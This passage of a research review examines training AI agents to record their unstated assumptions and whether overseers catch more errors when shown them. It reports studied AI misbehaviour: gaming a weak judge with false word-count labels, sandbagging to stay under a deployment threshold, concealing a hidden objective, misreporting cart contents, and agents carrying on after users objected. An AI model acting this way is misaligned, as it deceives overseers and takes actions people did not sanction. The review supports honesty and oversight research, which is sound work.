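An agent can also lose reward for disclosing an assumption. In many setups a person or a judge model rates the whole reply, and a rater who likes confident, polished answers may mark down one that admits to a guess. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write software documentation, suggests that coarse rewards may explain why the agents it tested filled gaps in their evidence with plausible assumptions.

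An obvious fix is to reward the agent for declining to guess. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and a value *c* in between for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know". An attempt with probability *p* of success has an average reward of *p*, so the agent should fall back whenever *p* is below *c*.

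Standard training methods often failed to produce this behavior. In a maze where the agent could head for the goal or take an easy path to a safe square, agents trained with any tested *c* of 0.3 or more soon went to the safe square every time. With *c* at 0.1, they almost never did. Once nearly all of an agent's attempts end the same way, there are few different outcomes for training to compare, so the agent's behavior stops changing.

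Arora and colleagues avoided this by maximizing a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number, so training heavily penalizes the model when success becomes rare. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious version cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points.

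A fallback differs from a ledger entry because an agent that falls back doesn't do the task. But the collapse in the maze suggests that if a bonus for caution is added to the task reward, the agent may collect the bonus and stop doing the task.

### Rewarding models for listing readings and asking questions

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) is the closest experiment to training disclosure directly. Saparina and Lapata trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to respond to an ambiguous request with a list of interpretations and an answer for each. For example, in the request to show "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers.

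The reward was the model's recall on questions with several valid answers and its precision on questions with only one. The training data contained valid answers but no written interpretations, so the model had to work out the interpretations itself.

On ambiguous database questions, the trained model found every valid reading 74% of the time, compared with 4% for the same model with only a prompt and 18% for a model almost 60 times larger. People who checked a sample of the interpretations judged over 90% of them compatible with the accompanying answers.

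The model also listed too much. On clear questions about a passage of text, only 41% of its answers matched the answer key, the same as before training. It sometimes offered "The question is ambiguous" as an interpretation and "Unknown" as the answer. On clear database questions, 75% of its answers were right. Saparina and Lapata think this is partly because a program could check database answers exactly, whereas the reward for text questions relied on overlapping words.

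The experiment shows that training can teach a model to name the alternative readings of a request, which is a large part of writing a ledger entry. An agent paying an invoice also has to choose one reading and record its choice, which a model that answers every reading doesn't have to do.

Trinh and colleagues trained an agent to ask for information that was missing or unclear in its tasks. People removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each software or database task and stored them in a registry. The agent's question tool returned the missing information only if the question targeted an item in the registry. The agent earned a reward of 0.3 for each such question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the fraction of registered items it had found.

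Under the per-question reward alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a one in four chance of being useful, since 0.3 × 0.25 equals 0.1 × 0.75. The bonus at the end lowers that threshold further. The scheme therefore allows some needless questions. After training on 120 tasks, Qwen3 32B asked better questions and completed more of the held-out tasks.

This reward applies only to questions. If the agent guesses without asking, nothing in it encourages the agent to record the guess.

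### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward disclosure without rewarding or punishing what the model discloses. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a report on that answer. The report has three parts:

- a list of the instructions and goals, explicit and implicit, that the answer should have satisfied
- an analysis of whether it satisfied each one
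- a list of any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls

A separate judge model scores the report on how completely it lists the goals, how accurate its analysis is, and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score affects only the reward for the report, so a model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it got by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't expect the model to deceive the second judge as well. In their example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. A lie in the model's report might also fool the second judge half the time. But the model can easily show how the trick worked, and the judge can easily check it. If an honest report has more than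 a 50% chance of convincing the judge, it earns more reward on average than a lie.

OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge increasingly accepted this. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

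The main experiments tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking in situations designed to provoke cheating, scheming, hallucination and disobedience. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is out of all cases, including those where the model complied, so the share of broken instructions it failed to confess is higher.

### Why confessions may miss defaults

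According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This is reassuring for anyone worried about models that lie, but it is a problem for the ledger, because silent defaults also come from ambiguous instructions and choices the model may not notice.

Suppose the agent pays the Toronto invoice in Canadian dollars and then writes a confession. It lists its goals as paying 1,500 dollars to the supplier by 5 pm on 5 April, and it reports that it achieved all of them. The whole report could be an honest account of how the model understood the instruction. The choice of currency belongs in the third part of the confession, with the ambiguities, but the model will list it there only if it recognizes that the instruction was ambiguous.

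Neither OpenAI post gives a score for the third part alone. The January 2026 follow-up by Barak and colleagues gives some idea of how the tests treat it. Using a newer round of training, they sorted confessions by whether the model:

- linked the bad behavior to a goal it had failed to meet
- mentioned the behavior elsewhere, for instance among the uncertainties
- said it was unsure whether the behavior had occurred
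- didn't mention it
- denied it

When the model had misbehaved, a confession counted as good only if it admitted the misbehavior. Training made these admissions more common, mostly in place of reports that the model was unsure. It made little difference when the model had behaved well. A developer who wanted a ledger would have to change the standard for a good confession, because a default is often a reasonable judgment call that doesn't break any instruction. Listing the default accurately among the uncertainties would give the buyer what they need.

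Confessions improved in most tests of misbehavior but seemed to get worse in the test for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The prompt in that test included a warning that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. The model often admitted to giving wrong answers without explaining that it did so to stay under the limit. Similarly, an agent could record "Canadian dollars" but leave out that it had never opened the invoice.

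Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may report honestly on what the format covers and still leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. They also point out that the judge doesn't need the right answer, so developers can train confessions on ordinary tasks instead of building special ones. For a ledger, though, the judge would have to detect on its own that the buyer had never named a currency.

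A confession also comes after the answer, which may be too late for a payment.

### Training on admitted mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method, self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 factual questions at high-school level and made two short conversations from each. In one, the assistant gives the right answer, and in the other, a wrong one. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate both of the assistant's turns in these 770 conversations, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

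They then gave the model much longer tasks that had nothing to do with trivia. In one, the prompt told the model to book visitors' travel only on American Airlines, even though its flights were far more expensive, and to keep this instruction confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model almost always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98, and across four tasks it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details.

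Li and colleagues found that the admissions carried over only if the model was also trained on the wrong answers. Without that training, it no longer revealed any details of its objectives. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. In another version, the researchers used difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. When they correctly labeled its usual answer false in the training conversations, contradicting its belief, most of the carry-over disappeared. When they labeled that answer true, much of it returned.

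This could be a problem for ledger training. A trainer who has removed the currency from an instruction knows that "Canadian dollars" is an assumption, but the model may treat it as obvious from the word "Toronto". Training the model to write "assumed" would then resemble the version of the experiment that contradicted the model's beliefs, and the habit might not spread to other tasks. The comparison is loose, because the experiment was about facts and the ledger records where a value came from.

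The hidden objective was also easier to report than a silent default because it was written in the model's prompt. The model only had to be willing to reveal it. To report a default, a model must also notice that it has assumed one, which may be harder than being willing to reveal it.

As a side effect, the training made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. The original model followed the developer in 72% of these cases, and the trained model in 61%. Li and colleagues traced the drop to training the model to give wrong answers.

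### Honesty or thoroughness

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has questioned whether OpenAI's confession training made its model more honest. The model already confessed fairly well before training, and the tests put no clear pressure on it to lie in its confession. Marks's best guess is that the trained model became more thorough. He thinks training improves honesty only when the model would otherwise have been dishonest. This fits the result from Li and colleagues, since GPT-4.1 was already honest about wrong answers that somebody else had written and presented as its own.

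OpenAI researchers replied that they had checked the untrained model's missed confessions and found no deliberate omissions there either. They agreed that thoroughness might explain the gains but didn't rule out an improvement in honesty. They said the tests used different judging instructions from the training, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to score well with one judge. However, the training judge seemed to give longer confessions higher scores.

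More thorough reporting would make a ledger more useful even if the model were no more honest. The preference for length is a bigger concern because it could teach an agent to pad the ledger.

Marks also reports that a separate channel for honest statements has not clearly worked so far. His group trained models to always tell the truth in a special block of text, but this did no better than training the assistant to be honest in general and then asking it to use the block. A ledger would also be a separate block, so an agent may be no more candid there than in the rest of its output.

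### When nothing rewards disclosure

A developer might train an agent to keep a ledger and then continue with ordinary training on task success. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested how such further training affects a similar habit, honestly reporting failure. Their main task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first trained a small model on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples of honestly reporting failure, then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions.

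They repeated the second stage 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the puzzles and the random choices in the model's attempts. The table shows the lowest and highest results in this and other settings. Disclosure is the share of failed attempts in which the model reported that it had failed.

| Model and task | Runs | Disclosure | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
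| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown, told in the prompt to report failure | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% |

In the first row, the standard deviation of disclosure was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. Average disclosure fell slightly, from 68% before reinforcement learning to 63% after it, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss this variation. A single training run could produce a model that discloses a lot or very little, and the solve rate wouldn't show which.

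Tiny differences in training led to very different disclosure rates. With the same seed, splitting the same calculations into different batches changed only the rounding, yet disclosure ranged from 19% to 85%. In another test, Feng and colleagues made ten copies of a half-trained model and continued training each with different random choices, and the copies finished with disclosure between 11% and 88%.

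The same cause seems to affect behaviors other than admitting failure. The researchers also taught the model to begin some answers with "Thanks for the question", with no rule for when to do so. After reinforcement learning, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of answers, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, all 20 runs followed the rule at least 99% of the time, although using the phrase still had no effect on the reward. This suggests tying ledger entries to a clear trigger, such as filling a form field with a value that appears in neither the instruction nor any document the agent has opened.

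Another remedy penalized the model for drifting from its starting behavior on failed attempts. In the main setting, this roughly halved the spread in disclosure but lowered the solve rate by six points. In the 7B model, the spread fell by two-thirds and the solve rate rose by seven points.

Feng and colleagues also tried rewarding disclosure directly. The reward could create or restore the habit, but only while the model still produced some reports to reinforce. In a test on code, reward alone failed once the model had stopped producing reports.

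These results come from small models solving puzzles, and small tests with Gemma and Phi models didn't show the same large spread. Admitting failure also differs from recording a default, because a failed puzzle has a definite wrong answer, while a default may turn out to be right. But if training doesn't reward the ledger, it could drift in the same way.

### A training scheme with planted gaps

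A developer could combine these methods as follows. The scheme is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

1. Start with a complete task, such as "Pay the Toronto supplier's invoice for 1,500 Canadian dollars from the sterling account on 5 April 2027, and pay the transfer fees yourself."
2. Remove some of the values and store them in a registry. In this case, remove the currency, the account and who pays the fees, and write the date as 05/04/2027. Check that another value would also fit the instruction and would change the result.
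3. Keep some copies of the task complete. In others, leave the missing value in a document the agent can open.
4. Let the agent do the task and write ledger entries as it works.
5. Score the payment against the original task, and use that score to train only the agent's actions.
6. Score the ledger against the registry by recall and precision, and use that score to train only the text of the entries.

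The complete copies in the third step keep the agent from learning to list the currency every time, so an empty ledger should earn full marks on them. The copies with a document teach the agent to look before it assumes. If the agent finds the currency in the invoice, an entry calling it "assumed" is false.

Some of the gaps should become apparent only once the agent starts working. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, its questions covered 11% of the missing items, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database.

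Keeping the two scores separate is harder than in OpenAI's method. Ledger entries come between actions instead of after the whole answer, so the trainer has to assign different rewards to different parts of the same transcript. But a combined score could encourage the agent to leave the invoice unopened so that it has an assumption to disclose.

Some evidence also suggests that a combined score would be inefficient. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes training tool-using agents for conversations in which the user leaves out details. The researchers tried rewarding agents for accurate written summaries of the task's state. Among attempts at the same task, the summary's accuracy barely correlated with success (between −0.07 and 0.04), so the extra reward mostly added noise. When agents wrote the summary once, after the conversation, they learned to write it but got no better at the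 task. That would be acceptable for a ledger, whose purpose is to inform the buyer.

### How the wrong reward produces padding or silence

Suppose the trainer has planted all four gaps from the invoice example, and the agent could write any of these ledgers.

| Ledger | Entries | Planted gaps listed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Padded | 40 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
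| Minimal | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

If the trainer rewards only recall, the padded ledger scores highest. An extra entry can't lower recall and might raise it, so the agent has no reason to stop at 40. The buyer then has to find four important entries among 36 useless ones. Rewarding only precision favors the minimal ledger, and the buyer learns about just one of the four gaps.

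F1 favors the careful ledger but still rewards some padding. An extra entry raises the expected F1 if the chance that it is a real gap exceeds half the current score. For the careful ledger, that threshold is 37.5%, so the agent can raise its expected score by adding an entry that is probably wrong. A trainer who wanted shorter ledgers could give precision more weight.

F1 also weights every gap equally. An agent that omits the currency loses as much of its score as one that omits the transfer fees. The trainer could weight each gap by the money at stake, which would bring the score closer to what the buyer cares about.

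A trainer can also teach the agent to omit gaps by penalizing the wrong guesses that the ledger reveals. Suppose the trainer gives 0.1 for each real gap the agent lists but subtracts 0.5 if the entry reveals a wrong guess. If the agent guesses the currency wrong 40% of the time, an entry about it earns 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.1 on average. Omitting the entry earns 0, so the agent learns to omit it.

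Recording a guess that is wrong only 10% of the time still earns the agent 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on average, so it keeps recording such guesses. It stops when the chance of error exceeds 20%. This penalty produces a ledger that lists the safe guesses and omits the risky ones. Such a ledger may be worse than an empty one, because the buyer could assume it is complete.

An agent that makes a wrong payment should lose its task reward whether or not it mentioned the payment in the ledger, and it should get credit for a ledger entry whether or not the payment was right. A trainer could accidentally penalize the agent for making the entry, for example by letting the judge who rates the payment read the ledger first.

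Precision also penalizes accurate entries when the registry is incomplete. The "complete" task above doesn't specify whether to send the payment by the standard or the express service. If the agent records that choice, the entry matches nothing in the registry, and the agent's precision falls. Over many tasks, this would teach the agent to report only the kinds of gap the trainer had thought of. A judge could review unmatched entries and exclude the valid ones from the calculation, but a judge that prefers long reports would allow padding again.

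### Gaps nobody planted

An agent trained this way would be useful only if it also recorded gaps that arise naturally. Several experiments show that related skills carry over to new tasks. Trinh and colleagues found that training on database tasks improved the agent's questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Saparina and Lapata's trained model found every valid reading for 49% of the questions in a second database test it had not trained on, compared with 9% with prompting alone. A version trained to imitate examples also got 9%, so training with a reward seems to have produced a more general skill than imitation did.

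*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) gave a customer-service test to a model trained to ask questions in a different setting. The model's questions brought up 32 to 51 percentage points more of the records the task required than they did before training. But about half of its questions about airline bookings nearly repeated earlier ones, slightly more than before training, so a tendency to repeat questions may carry over too.

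These results are weaker evidence about the invoice case than they seem. In Trinh and colleagues' study, people planted the gaps in both the training and test tasks, and they chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing. One task asked about "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick", a gap that is fairly easy to notice because no particular number comes to mind. The currency gap in the invoice is harder to notice because "Canadian dollars" comes to mind immediately and is often right. To train agents to notice silent defaults, developers would need to plant many gaps with an obvious but sometimes wrong answer.

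Removing a value from an instruction can also leave traces that the agent may learn to detect. If an editor deletes "Canadian dollars" from a carefully written instruction, the sentence may read as if something is missing, whereas instructions that people leave incomplete themselves usually read naturally. Trainers could reduce this problem by having people rewrite the edited instructions, or by using real requests and asking the users what they had meant.

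Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general limit on this kind of training. If feedback depends only on what an agent does, no training strategy can be certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers people would judge to be true, rather than the answers it believes.

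Training an agent to keep a ledger has the same difficulty. One agent might learn to list what it assumed, and another to list what a trainer would probably have removed. Both could get perfect scores on planted gaps, but they would differ on the express service, which the trainer never considered. The theorem rules out only certainty, so training might still produce the first kind of agent most of the time. Developers would have to test the trained agent on ordinary requests to find out, and the results from Feng and colleagues suggest repeating the training several times before trusting the answer.

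## Whether overseers catch more errors when they see the assumptions

Suppose training works, and the agent writes an honest entry for every material default. The buyer in London still has to do something with the entries. Studies of how people supervise AI measure at least four different outcomes, and a tool can improve one without improving the others:

- Feeling in control: the buyer is comfortable letting the agent pay, because the ledger shows what it assumed.
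- Understanding: the buyer can say, without looking, that the agent is paying in Canadian dollars and that nobody told it to.
- Detection: the buyer realizes that the invoice is in US dollars, so the payment is wrong.
- Timely correction: the buyer cancels the payment before 5 pm on Friday.

Only the last of these affects what the supplier receives on Monday. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a ledger helps people catch wrong currencies, units or time zones. The closest studies are about web research, writing, data analysis and programming.

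### Feeling in control

Letting users edit an AI's assumptions can increase their feeling of control more than it improves their results, as an early study with GPT-4 Turbo shows. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) first watched 15 people analyze data with ChatGPT. Of the 301 prompts they wrote, 36 corrected an assumption the AI had made. The researchers then built two systems that let users edit the assumptions directly. One listed all of them at the start, grouped by column of data, and the other worked through the task in steps and listed a few before each step. A third system, built for comparison, worked like a chatbot and also listed its assumptions, but users could change them only by sending another message.

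Eighteen experienced Python users each did two tasks with every system, for a total of 108 task episodes. Each task contained two problems that the AI always got wrong without help. For example, one was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products, and the AI overlooked that the data listed Nivea under several sub-brands.

Participants felt significantly more in control with the two editable systems than with the chatbot, and said that checking and correcting the AI was easier. But 31 times, a participant declared a task finished while an error remained, and the experimenter had to give a hint. This happened 13 times with the chatbot, 10 times with the system that listed everything at the start and 8 times with the step-by-step one. These differences were not significant (p = 0.606), and neither were those in completion time.

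The trend favors editing, but with 18 people it could easily be chance. The study also can't show whether seeing assumptions helps, because all three systems displayed them. One participant said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical", which is a warning for anyone designing a read-only ledger. The experimenter had also told participants that their job was to find the AI's mistakes, so people may well miss more in ordinary use.

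### Understanding what the agent did

People can approve an agent's work without learning much about it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, showed each change for approval and summarized what it had done. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent worked faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

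The experiment had no group that used the agent without summaries, so the summaries may still have helped. But they didn't make up for not writing the code. Students who automatically accepted the agent's edits also tended to understand less.

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*. Aporia is a coding assistant that turns design choices into yes-or-no questions before it writes the program. For a website that manages papers submitted to a conference, it might ask whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Aporia saves the answers in a list called the Decision Bank, which the programmer can edit at any time.

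Fourteen programmers did one task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent. Both tools used the same model. The tasks left many decisions open, such as which users could see which details of a paper. Afterwards, without access to the code, the programmers described the rules their program followed, and the researchers compared these descriptions with what the code did.

With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules participants described conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. For example, one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing about a paper, but the program let them open the PDF.

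The measure closest to silent defaults is the number of rules in the code that the programmer never mentioned. For example, the program ranked reviewers alphabetically, and one participant said nothing about how it ranked them. Programmers left out an average of 1.71 such rules with Aporia and 2.57 with Claude Code, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.124). A study of 14 people could easily miss a real improvement of this size. So far, there is evidence that Aporia's users were more often right about the rules they described, but not that they knew about more of the choices nobody had discussed.

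The programmers had also made these decisions themselves. They made about three times as many with Aporia as with Claude Code, mostly by answering Aporia's questions. A question you answered is easier to remember than a log entry someone else wrote, so the result is better evidence for clarifying questions than for a ledger that the buyer reads afterwards. Answering didn't guarantee thought, though, and one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

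### Detecting a plausible error

People are bad at finding errors that raise no warning, such as a payment in the wrong currency. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes code that passed them despite a defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

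Errors are also harder to notice when the result looks normal. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave a coding test to applicants for research jobs at an international organization. They randomly varied whether a simple mistake would lead to an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected.

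*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a default that changes the answer. A company wants to know how many items customers bought in November and later returned. The AI answers five because it counts every unit, but the analysts want the number of different products, which is two. Neither number looks odd. The researchers watched 22 professional analysts check AI-written analyses. The analysts usually began by working out what the AI had done, and examined the data more closely once they noticed a problem. The paper recommends that tools show users what the AI assumed about the data.

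The buyer might see a payment of £833 for the Toronto invoice and not question it, although the correct amount is £1,167. An entry showing both amounts, and the currency assumed for each, would at least give the buyer a reason to ask which is right.

The closest test of this idea is in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies. In the first, 12 people used the web-browsing agent's existing display, which listed every step. With a person supervising, the result was still wrong in five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna appetizers and in ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In the second study, the researchers tried three kinds of summary. They then built a new interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

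Twelve people tested this interface in the third study. The table gives each difference from the old display in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary.

| Outcome | Difference with the new interface |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | 0.65 shorter |
| Accuracy | 0.18 higher, which the researchers did not consider meaningful |
| Confidence that the agent was right, when the participant had missed an error | 0.85 higher |

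The gain in speed fits with other work. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people took an average of 44 seconds to answer questions about what a coding agent had done with a structured display, compared with almost 100 seconds with the ordinary log. The increase in misplaced confidence in the 12-person study is more worrying, because it suggests that a clear account of the agent's assumptions can reassure people who should be suspicious. But that study was very small, and its new interface changed more than the display of assumptions, so it can't establish which feature had which effect.

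### The experiment on AI-written plans

The largest experiment on assumptions is by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who recruited 214 people online. Each participant reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans and carried it through to the drafts. One plan had a wrong step, another lacked a necessary step, and a third had irrelevant steps. The other two plans had no errors.

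Participants rated how ready the draft was, did the exercise assigned to their group, and then rated it again and wrote feedback. In the assumptions exercise, they picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, choosing from a list or writing their own answer. In the "what if" exercise, they picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. One group did both exercises, and the control group only clicked "Proceed".

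Feedback counted as accurate if it identified the planted error or correctly found none. Overreliance meant accepting a draft that contained an error, and underreliance meant rejecting a draft that didn't.

The assumptions group had the highest accuracy and the lowest overreliance, but it differed significantly only from the "what if" group (p = 0.04 for accuracy, p = 0.008 for overreliance). It did not differ significantly from the control group in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, so the experiment doesn't show that thinking about assumptions works better than clicking "Proceed". The "what if" exercise may have distracted people, since that group did worst.

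A second analysis, in the appendix, adjusts for differences between participants and tasks. It ranks the groups in exactly the opposite order.

| Group | People | Rank in accuracy, main analysis | Adjusted accuracy, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1st | 33% |
| Both exercises | 59 | 2nd | 42% |
| Control | 60 | 3rd | 52% |
| "What if" | 50 | 4th | 58% |

The appendix describes these results as consistent with the main ones, but as printed they are not. The most likely explanation is that the second analysis counted mistakes as successes. This would also explain why it shows people doing better on the drafts with errors, while the main analysis shows them doing worse. If so, the adjusted figures are error rates, and the assumptions group did best after all. Even then, it is unclear whether the difference from the control group is statistically significant, because the appendix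 gives p = 0.002 in one place and p = 0.33 in another, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The exercise also differs from reading a ledger because participants had to work out the assumptions themselves. None of the planted errors was a wrong value, such as the wrong currency, either. Still, a separate set of 12 interviews shows how a ledger might help. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. The exercise led this person back to a step in the plan that assumed information missing from the source material.

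### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

The content of an entry may matter as much as whether the buyer sees one. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate, with help from another AI that searched the web. They focused on 280 sentences for which this assistant had low confidence. It judged about 60% of these correctly, compared with about 69% for people working alone.

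Different groups saw different parts of the assistant's work. Overall accuracy rose to 73.3% in the group that saw only search results and quoted evidence. On sentences the assistant had judged correctly, this group's accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. On sentences the assistant had judged wrongly, the group's accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% for people without help.

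Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy to about 86% when the assistant was right. But when the assistant was wrong, it made them significantly less accurate than they would have been alone, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

An entry has to state the agent's choice so the buyer can check it, but it can present the reason as evidence or as an argument. "Supplier is in Toronto; no invoice or past payment found" gives the buyer facts to compare with what they know, while "Canadian dollars is the standard currency for a Toronto supplier" encourages the buyer to agree. The experiment suggests that the first version is safer, although judging facts is only loosely similar to checking a payment.

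The benefit also depended on experience. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, seeing evidence no longer improved their accuracy on these sentences, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than they were with no help. An accountant who pays suppliers every day may therefore gain less from a ledger of the agent's assumptions than someone who does it twice a year.

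People can still catch errors that other programs miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person working with a team of AI agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the specialized agents introduced. These shares are small, partly because the agents also checked one another. The agents often found problems through code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense. A buyer who knows that this supplier always bills in US dollars has a similar advantage over the agent.

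### Correcting the error in time

An overseer may notice an error too late to stop a payment. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents in which agents failed their users, separates what has to go right after an agent makes an error. Somebody has to notice the error before it affects later actions or other people, there has to be time to stop the agent, and the attempt to stop it has to work. If all that fails, the people affected need a way to undo the action or get compensation.

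In some incidents, agents completed important actions before anyone could have reacted. In 25 of the 42 cases where intervention failed, the agent carried on or went further after the user objected. This matters for the ledger because a buyer who replies "it's US dollars" on Thursday still depends on the agent to act on the reply. A button that cancels the payment directly at the bank would be safer.

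*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output and need to supervise it while it works. But in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants closely watched an agent use websites, and many still missed quick actions such as adding items to a cart. One participant expected one item at the checkout and was surprised to find four.

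*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, in which the method of oversight affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. If the same is true of payments, holding the money until the buyer confirms the currency might prevent more errors than describing the assumed currency more clearly.

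### Whether a tidy ledger gives false assurance

One participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* used an agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. The participant could have checked the cart, and might have done so if the log had been less clear.

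The log in this case was wrong, but even a ledger with only true entries can mislead a buyer who assumes it is complete. Kasibatla and colleagues note a similar risk, that Aporia may fail to ask an important question. Nobody has measured how much an omission from a ledger affects what people check, but a calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much it could matter.

Suppose an agent makes 100 payments with a wrong default. Without a ledger, the buyer looks over each payment and catches 40 of the errors. With a ledger, the buyer concentrates on the entries and catches 80% of the listed errors but only 10% of the rest.

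| Wrong defaults listed | Caught from the list | Caught elsewhere | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ledger | – | 40 | 40 |
| 80 of 100 | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| 30 of 100 | 24 | 7 | 31 |

With these numbers, the ledger helps if it lists more than about 43% of the wrong defaults, and does harm if it lists fewer. In general, its recall (the share of wrong defaults it lists) must exceed (*u* − *m*) ÷ (*l* − *m*), where *u* is the share of errors the buyer catches without a ledger, and *l* and *m* are the shares of listed and unlisted errors they catch with one. In the study of engineering briefs, Codex's source tags would easily have met this condition, since it had tagged an assumption in all eight wrong specifications.

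A ledger that passes this test can still lose the buyer money. In the example, the buyer's chance of catching an unlisted error falls from 40% to 10%. If the agent reliably lists minor details, such as the payment reference, but sometimes omits the currency, the buyer catches more errors but loses more money.

Requiring a source tag on every important field would reduce the risk, since an empty space next to "transfer fees" would stand out. But it would make the ledger longer, and the buyer might skip more of it.

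### The missing trial

A trial could settle much of this at moderate cost. People who regularly pay bills or place orders would each review 12 tasks that an agent had prepared but not yet carried out. The tasks would include the mix of correct work, silent defects and visible failures used by Dissanayake and colleagues.

| Tasks | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 6 | Everything correctly |
| 3 | Assumed a wrong value: US dollars for Canadian, feet for meters, and Toronto time for London time |
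| 2 | Assumed the right value but converted it wrongly |
| 1 | Made an error that the software visibly rejected |

Participants would also get a folder of emails and old invoices that the agent had not seen, because they would need some knowledge of the supplier to tell that US dollars was wrong. The two conversion errors would test whether a true entry, such as "assumed Canadian dollars", makes people more likely to approve a wrong amount.

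The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four groups:

- The first sees the agent's usual closing message.
- The second also sees a complete ledger.
- The third sees a ledger that omits the wrong defaults but lists other, harmless ones.
- The fourth sees a plain summary of the same length as the ledger, which doesn't mention assumptions.

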